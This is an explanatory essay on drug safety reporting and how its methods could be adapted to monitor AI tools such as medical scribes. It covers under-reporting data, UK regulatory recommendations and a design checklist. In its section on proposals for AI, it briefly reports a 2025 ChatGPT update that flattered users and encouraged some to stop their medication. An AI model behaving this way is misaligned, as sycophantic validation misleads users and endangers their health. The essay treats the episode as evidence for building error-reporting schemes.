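The American figures come from *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022), which also looked for published research supporting the FDA's decisions. Other researchers had studied 57 of the resolved signals, and their work corroborated the FDA's action in only 17 (30%). Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the FDA either relies on unpublished evidence or sometimes acts before anyone has evaluated the risk thoroughly. Acting early can still be reasonable when the action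 is a new line on a label, since the line takes little effort to add and the agency can revise it. But this means the 78% mostly measures label changes, and the study didn't test whether doctors prescribed differently afterwards.

Of the EU committee's 60 signals for 2025, 43% had led to an update by the end of the year. Another 21 were still under assessment, and the chikungunya vaccine had gone to a separate review.

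Regulators discard most suspicions long before they reach the committee, so none of these percentages is the chance that a doctor's report will change anything. In 2025 EMA examined 1,201 potential signals in detail. It closed 894 of them (74%), was still watching or reviewing 274, and sent 33 (2.7%) to the committee. National authorities supplied the committee's other 27 signals.

The year's 1.77 million reports and 26 updates work out to about 68,000 reports per update, a ratio that understates what the reports achieve. Many describe reactions already on the label, a signal may draw on reports from earlier years, and regulators also change labels after the periodic safety reviews that companies must submit. About a third of EMA's potential signals came from sources other than the database, mainly scientific literature.

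In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) tracked drugs instead of signals, following 560 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. Over a median of 12 years, 130 of them (23%) had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or a public safety communication. The figure excludes ordinary label changes, so it covers only the more serious problems.

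### Why the system works when most reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% had not. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. These figures are 20 years old, and online forms may have helped since, but no newer review seems to have replaced them. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call under-reporting a major limitation. In an earlier review, they linked it strongly to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

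The ratios can stay the same despite heavy under-reporting if it is even. If doctors reported 6% of every kind of reaction to every drug, all four numbers in the table would shrink in proportion, and drug X's PRR would still be 10. But the warning would come later, because about 50 patients would have to suffer a reaction before a regulator could expect the three reports that the common rule requires. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem because it distorts the ratio itself.

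Some reactions are so rare without a drug that a few reports are enough to prompt action. After the FDA approved felbamate for epilepsy, doctors reported cases of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, at several times the historical rate. In 1994 the agency and the manufacturer advised doctors to stop using it in most patients. A review cited by Singh and Loke found that about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, such as boxed warnings and withdrawals, relied on case reports.

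The law also makes up for some of the reports doctors don't file by requiring companies to pass on any suspected reaction they learn of, within 15 days if it is serious and, in the EU, within 90 days if it isn't. Companies supplied 86% of the reports about marketed medicines that EudraVigilance received in 2025. They met the deadlines for 80% to 97% of reports, depending on the type, while national authorities met them for 71% to 86%. A doctor who mentions the hepatitis to drug X's manufacturer has therefore probably started a report, even without filling in a form.

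Companies were less useful when the EU asked them to search its database for signals. Under a pilot that ran from 2018 to 2025, they sent regulators 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal. The EU has dropped the requirement. Companies can raise concerns in other ways, such as periodic reviews, so these numbers don't cover everything they found.

Regulators can also compel a response. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and new safety studies. The same law requires the agency to publish a quarterly list of the potential safety signals it finds. The FDA warns in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a listing doesn't mean the drug causes the harm. It updates each quarter's list until it has decided what to do, so anyone can see which signals are still unresolved.

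Common codes make drug safety monitoring possible on a large scale. EMA forwarded 658,743 reports to the WHO in 2025, and analysts there could combine them with reports from other continents without first working out whether two countries meant the same reaction.

### Slow warnings and hostile companies

The system is poor at detecting when a drug causes a condition that is already common. When an older patient has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a clinical trial rather than case reports confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

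Warnings can also come late when the evidence is in a published trial. Singh and Loke describe a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone. After they excluded one benign tumour, 14 of 2,605 patients on the drug had developed bladder cancer, compared with five of 2,633 on placebo. The trial's investigators had dismissed 11 tumours that appeared within a year, which they considered too soon for the drug to be the cause. Singh and Loke complain that doctors and patients waited nearly five years for a warning after the 2005 results. Those results were a good reason to investigate quickly, especially as animal studies had already linked the drug to bladder cancer. But they were not "conclusive proof", as Singh and Loke call them, because the data were compatible with anything from almost no added risk to nearly eight times the risk.

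Doernberg and colleagues followed drugs approved before and after the 2007 law took effect. Among those with a major safety action in their first five years, the median time to the first such action was 3.1 years for drugs approved before the law took effect and 1.8 years for those approved afterwards. Across all the drugs, the law made no statistically significant difference to the timing.

Clinicians who publish a warning, rather than only filing a report, can face hostility from the manufacturer. For *Caveat Medicus* (2019), Bennett, Schooley and colleagues interviewed 14 people, nearly all clinicians, who had investigated serious harms from cancer drugs and devices. Twelve described the manufacturer's response as negative. One was threatened with a defamation suit, and another said that a company had asked their colleagues for "dirt" on them. A third was meeting a company's scientists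 when the chief executive came in to look at "the [expletive] who lost us 2 billion dollars". The other two had better experiences, including a trainee whom the company helped to find more cases.

Two interviewees found FDA staff collaborative and five found them neutral, but the others described them as negative or unresponsive. One interviewee had filed more than 60 reports through the FDA's MedWatch programme and never heard back.

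Most of the 14 investigations preceded a boxed warning or a meeting of the FDA's advisers, so these warnings were unusually successful. The interviewees had also worked with the research networks behind the study or with people close to them, so their accounts may not be typical. The study doesn't include clinicians who gave up before publishing. Eleven of the 14 interviewees thought that someone other than the treating clinician, such as an independent watchdog, should be responsible for improving drug safety.

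## Adapting drug safety reporting to AI

To monitor AI scribes, a regulator could copy much of the drug safety reporting system almost unchanged. Other parts work only because a tablet's contents stay the same from month to month and its packet names the active ingredient.

### What carries over

The easiest part of drug safety reporting to copy is its low standard of evidence. A doctor whose software drops a "no" can't tell which part of the software caused the error, so a scheme that required proof of cause would reject most of the reports it needs. A valid drug report has four elements, and an AI report could also have four: a reporter whom staff can contact, a named product, a dated output and a reason for thinking the output was wrong. Unlike a drug report, it wouldn't require a patient, so a teacher could use the same form to report a wrongly flagged essay.

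Pooling reports would work for AI too. But the most valuable feature to copy may be drug companies' duty to pass on the reports they receive, which produces most of the reports in the EU's drug database. Under a similar rule, a scribe vendor that received the doctor's support ticket would have to send it to the body running the scheme and to the supplier of the language model, so the doctor wouldn't need to know who that supplier was. Forwarding every misheard word would overwhelm the recipients, so vendors could be required to forward only errors that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so, and to report monthly totals for the rest.

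Drug monitoring is a poor model for giving feedback to people who report problems, since clinicians who report to the FDA may never hear back. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a better model. It passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond, as Dai, Raji and colleagues describe. They criticise the bureau for settling complaints one at a time, and know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in its database. They may understate the database's influence, because the bureau says it uses complaints to guide its inspections and enforcement. Still, academics have found worrying trends in the same data. An AI scheme should answer each reporter and also search all the reports for patterns.

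### What doesn't carry over

A drug's composition stays the same, but a vendor can change an AI scribe without telling anyone. An analyst who pools a year of reports about one scribe may be mixing several versions, and a fault that appeared in November will look mild when averaged with the ten good months before it. Each report therefore needs a version number, or at least a date that staff can match to the vendor's list of releases. Some scribes don't show a version number, so a reporting scheme would probably have to require vendors to supply one.

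One model can also be used in a medical scribe, a court transcription service and a newsroom tool. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by pooling reports about every brand that contains the same active substance. An AI scheme could do this only if vendors disclosed which models they use. But products that share a model can differ more than brands of the same tablet, which act almost identically. Two scribes built on one model can have different prompts and speech recognisers, and only one of them may omit words like "not". Analysts would therefore have to count reports by both product and model. If every scribe with a particular speech recogniser began reversing statements about allergies in the same week, and other scribes did not, analysts would know to investigate that recogniser.

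There is also no common list of codes for the failures practitioners see, such as a dropped negative or an invented examination, though device regulators have codes for some causes of AI failure. A scheme could start by collecting free-text reports and sorting them with a language model. Dai and colleagues point out that older methods of text analysis have also worked on complaints. Staff would need to check samples by hand, then turn the most common groups into codes.

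The lack of a regulator is the hardest gap to fill. When the EU's drug safety committee confirms a risk, companies have to rewrite the product information. Nobody has that power over an AI scribe that falls outside device law, and few authorities have similar power over an essay detector. Buyers could partly make up for this with contracts that require vendors to answer the scheme's findings within a set time.

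### What AI makes easier

A vendor can run the same recording through two versions of an AI scribe as often as it likes, but doctors can't treat the same patient for the same illness twice, once with a drug and once without it. The vendor's servers also count every note, whereas drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine. And a vendor can repair a hosted product for every clinic at once, while a new warning on a drug label helps only if doctors read it.

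Each of these advantages has limits. Recordings of consultations are sensitive, and some vendors delete them. The old version may no longer run if the model's developer has retired it. Vendors may treat usage figures as a trade secret. Central updates spread new faults as quickly as repairs, and they don't reach downloaded copies of a model like Whisper.

### A fivefold rise in reports

Suppose doctors who use one AI scribe file 12 reports of reversed allergy entries over 400,000 notes. The vendor then updates the scribe, and doctors file 15 reports over the next 100,000 notes. The reporting rate has risen fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 reports per 10,000 notes. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, five or six of the 27 reports should have come from the second period, and the probability of 15 or more would be about one in 20,000. Chance is a poor explanation for the rise, but with so few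 reports its true size could be from about twofold to twelvefold.

It doesn't follow that the scribe got worse. The number of reports depends on how often the scribe fails and on what share of the failures doctors report, and a change in either could produce these figures:

| | Notes | Reversed allergies | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 400,000 | 400 | 3% | 12 |
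| After, if the scribe got worse | 100,000 | 500 | 3% | 15 |
| After, if publicity prompted more reports | 100,000 | 100 | 15% | 15 |

A newspaper story about AI scribes and allergies could have made doctors check the allergy line more carefully. The update might also have added a button that made errors easier to report.

Two quick checks would help show whether the update caused the rise in reports. The first is to sort the reports by the date of the consultation instead of the date of filing, because publicity should also prompt reports about older notes. The second is to look at hospitals that haven't installed the update. If reports rose there too, the update is probably not the cause. Neither check is decisive, because few doctors reread old notes, and hospitals without the update wouldn't have the new button either.

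The stronger test is for the vendor to take a random sample of 10,000 recorded consultations and run each through both versions of the scribe, with the same template and settings. If publicity caused the rise, each version should reverse about ten allergies. If the scribe got worse, the old version should reverse about ten and the new one about 50. Software can pick out the consultations where the two notes differ on allergies, so clinicians only have to listen to those recordings, without knowing which version wrote which note.

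Rerunning only the 15 reported cases would bias the comparison against the new version, because it has already failed in all of them. If both versions drop a "no" at random in one note out of 1,000, the old version would almost certainly get all 15 right and look far better than it is. A random sample avoids this bias but has to be large. In the 142 consultations that Fox and colleagues used, even the worse version would be expected to make less than one such error.

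Because a scribe's output varies from run to run, the vendor should also run the old version twice on the same recordings to measure how often its output differs. The sample should include consultations from before and after the update, because the scribe's use may have changed. If clinics with many interpreters started using it in the month of the update, failures could have risen even if the software had not changed.

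If the new version turns out to be worse, the vendor can restore the old one the same day, but hospitals still have to deal with the notes already written. On these figures, about 500 patients have a reversed allergy entry and doctors have reported only 15, so someone should search the remaining notes for the rest.

### Four proposals for AI

Dai and colleagues call their design *aggregated individual reporting*. People who use or are affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it. The body that runs the scheme combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and acts when they show certain patterns. This commitment to act distinguishes the design from incident databases and most channels for reporting flaws. In one of their examples, a hospital group collects doctors' comments on an AI scribe, along with its drafts and the doctors' edits. If the comments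 show that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the group tells the vendor and gives its clinicians new guidance.

The rule works best if the body running the scheme sets the trigger in advance. For the invented scribe, it might require the vendor to rerun stored cases once a new version has drawn five reports at more than three times the earlier rate. The fifth report would arrive after about 33,000 notes, when the old rate would have produced only one. At the old rate, that many notes would produce five or more reports by chance about once in 270 times, so a body that watched hundreds of products, or checked after every report, would get some false alarms. Sequential tests limit these, and Dai and colleagues used one in earlier work on detecting unfair treatment.

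Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like drug safety reporting in mainstream use for AI, so the evidence comes from other cases. In 2021, American doctors noticed that some patients developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a Covid-19 vaccine. Analysis of the country's vaccine reports then helped show that the higher risk was mainly in younger men. In April 2025, after an update to ChatGPT, users posted examples of it flattering them and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts served the same purpose as pooling reports, by showing how many users had the same problem. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by restoring the previous version. A clinical error such as an AI tool omitting the word "no" would be unlikely to go viral.

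Counting reports doesn't guarantee a response. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos being watched, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube commented publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, a similar project on drivers' pay, helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. Such projects often depend on grants, and some disappear.

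Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven choices that anyone designing a scheme has to make. They don't propose a single scheme. The last column below shows one possible combination of choices for AI scribes, not one they recommend.

| Choice | Options | Possible answer for AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
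| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Learning, with penalties left to a separate process |
| Who reports to whom | Users, people harmed, companies, employees, outside groups, governments | Clinicians, patients and vendors report to a health safety body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has gone | A flaw, a flaw in a product in use, a near miss, or harm | Near misses and harm |
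| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for clinicians, mandatory for vendors |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, or regulatory action | Warnings to users and public totals, then an audit if the problem continues |

Eight of the nine industries had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Among technologies that can hurt people, AI is therefore unusual in relying on volunteers who collect news stories.

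The California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues is firmer about who should report. It favours requiring developers to report and allowing users to do so. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence, Lawrence and Ho (2025), sets out another plan, from Stanford University. According to Dai and colleagues, it examines reporting systems in fields such as public health and transport in much more depth than they do, and covers the organisational obstacles to regulation more fully. The four proposals are largely compatible. A government could use Wei and Heim's list to design a scheme, give developers the duty that the California report favours, and adopt Dai and colleagues' rule about patterns so that the reports are used.

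### What Britain has agreed to do

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Several would fill gaps in how doctors' warnings reach developers and regulators.

*MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) quotes one recommendation that the MHRA set up ways of identifying AI devices already in use, with "appropriate version control". Analysts could then compare reports from before and after an update. Another is that the MHRA keep matching its monitoring requirements to each device's risks, benefits and uncertainties. According to HTN, the Commission also wants more regular performance reports on AI devices, a process for manufacturers to report that a product is getting worse, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme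 and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

The government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), says the public should be able to search easily for safety information about a specific AI device, including adverse incidents. This is modelled on the MHRA's interactive profiles of medicines, which let anyone look up the suspected reactions reported for a drug. A profile of an AI device could be more informative if it also showed how many times each version had been used.

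On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, but most of the work remains to be done. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, and a plan with dates and responsibilities for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027. The MHRA has also invited applications for a new round of its AI Airlock, in which companies test products under the regulator's supervision. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), this round will focus on monitoring devices after sale.

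The most important item for the doctor with the faulty scribe may be a consultation, due in 2027, on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them. The recommendations on version control, public safety data and device monitoring would help little if the scribe isn't a device. HTN reports that the MHRA currently advises users of scribes that aren't devices to consider carefully what information and practices they need for safe deployment, which leaves much of the monitoring to each hospital.

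### Who should have to report

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary schemes miss most drug reactions. In *Mandatory Yellow Card reporting is essential to prevent harm*, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, warns that new technologies could put patients at risk without straightforward and reliable ways to report problems. Hughes was also the National Commission's deputy chair.

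But a legal duty can't make a doctor report an error they didn't notice, and it could make a doctor who noticed one late afraid to admit it. Voluntary reporting can work very well. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's systems, although reporting was mostly voluntary. Pilots and ground crews tend to notice a bird strike, and nobody blames them for it. A missing "no" in a scribe's note is easy to overlook, and having signed the note is embarrassing, so voluntary reporting will probably never capture close to 91% of scribe errors.

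The best arrangement is to require companies and hospitals to report problems and to make reporting easy for individuals. Companies have the logs and staff to do it, and a regulator can check whether they complied. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to give users a way to report problems.

The duty to report should also cover products that work as their makers intended. Otherwise, a vendor that regards occasionally dropping the word "no" as normal performance would not have to report it. The Patient Safety Commissioner cites a recommendation from England's health safety investigator that the NHS and the MHRA find a way to share data on device incidents, "including where devices function as designed".

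### Who should see the reports

There are strong reasons to publish reports of problems with AI tools. Hospitals choosing an AI scribe need to know what has gone wrong with it elsewhere, and researchers can find patterns that an overworked regulator misses. But a detailed report can identify a patient, and doctors may not report a problem if colleagues or lawyers could read what they wrote. Companies also fear, with some reason, that readers will mistake the number of reports for a measure of danger.

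The scheme would protect reporters by keeping their names and full reports confidential, but it would publish each product's name, the type of error, the number of reports and the number of uses. Publishing the number of uses would address much of the companies' complaint about raw report counts, and a company that refused to supply it would have little reason to object when readers looked at the raw count.

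People who fear for their jobs should be able to file fully anonymous reports. These shouldn't be the default, because staff can't ask an anonymous doctor what the patient said or tell them what happened after the report.

### One national body or several

Practitioners already struggle to work out where to send a report. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) says that respondents to the MHRA's call for evidence complained about inconsistent reporting. *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes wide support for a centralised system. A single body would also be the most likely to notice that a speech recogniser was adding words nobody had said in hospitals and courtrooms at the same time.

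Separate bodies have expertise and legal powers that a general AI office would lack. A medical regulator understands why a false aspirin allergy is dangerous, and a vehicle regulator can order a recall. Other industries have often kept several reporting channels. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. In the United States, pesticide reports pass between farm workers, poison centres, doctors, state governments and several federal agencies. Different reporters also notice different incidents. In an emergency department study cited by Wei and Heim, staff reports identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others.

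A practical compromise is to collect reports through a single entry point in a common format, then forward them to whichever body has authority over the product. Wei and Heim describe two such arrangements: one main system with different forms for different reporters, as in the FDA's MedWatch, and separate systems that share a reporting standard. The national body would keep a copy of every report and search for patterns across sectors. It should also take reports that no sector body will accept, which would currently include many about scribes and essay detectors.

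### Reports or continuous monitoring

Automatic monitoring can detect problems even when doctors are too tired to report them. A hospital can track how much of each draft doctors rewrite and get an alert within days of a bad update. The National Commission recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, and the Royal College of Radiologists particularly welcomed this recommendation. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says performance can change once a system is in routine use. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the cases of the sepsis model and the school bus software both support it.

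However, monitoring only measures what its designers thought to measure. A program that tracks edits will miss every error the doctor also missed, and one that compares notes with transcripts can't detect a word the speech recogniser left out. Probably nobody would have built a check for notes that record a physical examination during a telephone consultation until someone noticed one.

Developers have tried to find unexpected problems automatically. Anthropic's Clio groups large numbers of conversations with Claude and labels each group, partly to find patterns nobody had thought to look for. Dai and colleagues argue that this gives different information from reports, because a record of all conversations doesn't show which ones users considered harmful.

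The two methods work best in sequence. For example, when a doctor reports a reversed allergy that the software wasn't checking for, the vendor can write a check that looks for this error in every note and run it after each update. The check then finds cases that doctors would never have reported. This also makes under-reporting less damaging, since one good report can be enough to prompt a check.

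### Would more reports only add noise?

A small regulator can't read every report. Some users will report correct outputs as errors, some will report the same event repeatedly, and a few may try to damage a product they dislike. Dai and colleagues take this risk seriously, citing online campaigns in which crowds post hostile reviews.

How much harm noise does depends on how much there is. In the invented example, suppose doctors also file mistaken reports at a steady rate, before and after the update:

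| Mistaken reports per 10,000 notes | All reports per 10,000 notes, before | All reports per 10,000 notes, after | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 times |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 1.1 times |

With one mistaken report per 10,000 notes, most of the reports filed before the update are wrong, but the rise is still visible, and the probability of a jump that large by chance is under 1%. With ten mistaken reports per 10,000 notes, the real change can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. The objection is therefore right about a scheme that accepts every report without sorting. If triage removed nine tenths of the mistaken reports, however, the last row would match the one above it. Asking for a screenshot would remove many of them, as would asking what the output should have said.

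Noise in the reports is more dangerous when it comes in bursts, because it can look like a signal. Counting reports can't distinguish the two, but rerunning stored cases can, since a hostile campaign doesn't change what an AI scribe does with a recording. Drug regulators have much weaker tools and close most of the potential signals they examine, but they still find some that justify a new warning.

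The main constraint is staff. A government that opens a reporting channel without paying people to read the reports will get the result the critics predict. Jennifer Dixon, head of the National Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, similarly said the real test for monitoring would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to do it at the scale now needed.

### A checklist for judging a scheme

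A practitioner, hospital or lawmaker can put these questions to any scheme for reporting AI failures:

- Can people report a near miss, without proof of the cause, in a few minutes?
- Does the scheme accept reports about products that no regulator covers?
- Does each report record the product and its version, or a date from which staff can work out the version?
- Do vendors have to forward reports to the scheme and to their suppliers?
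- Does the scheme keep the reporter's name from the vendor and the employer?
- Has the body running it published the patterns that will trigger an investigation, and who must then act by what date?
- Can it obtain logs and usage figures, and have the vendor rerun stored cases?
- Does every reporter learn the outcome?
- Does its funding last beyond the next grant, and could a developer threaten it?

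A scheme can have good answers to all of these and still achieve nothing, so it should also publish figures at least once a year:

| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Reports by product and version, with near misses separate from harm | Shows where problems are building up |
| Number of uses of each version | Turns counts into rates |
| Share of reports from practitioners, companies and the public | Shows who isn't reporting |
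| Errors found in a random audit, and the share that anyone had reported | Measures under-reporting |
| Median time to acknowledge, sort and close a report | Reveals backlogs |
| Patterns investigated, and how many closed without action | Shows whether anyone searches the reports |
| Changes to products, with the time from the first report | Measures whether warnings work, and how fast |
| Failure rate before and after each change | Shows whether the repair worked |
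| Share of reporters who learned the outcome | Tests the promise of feedback |
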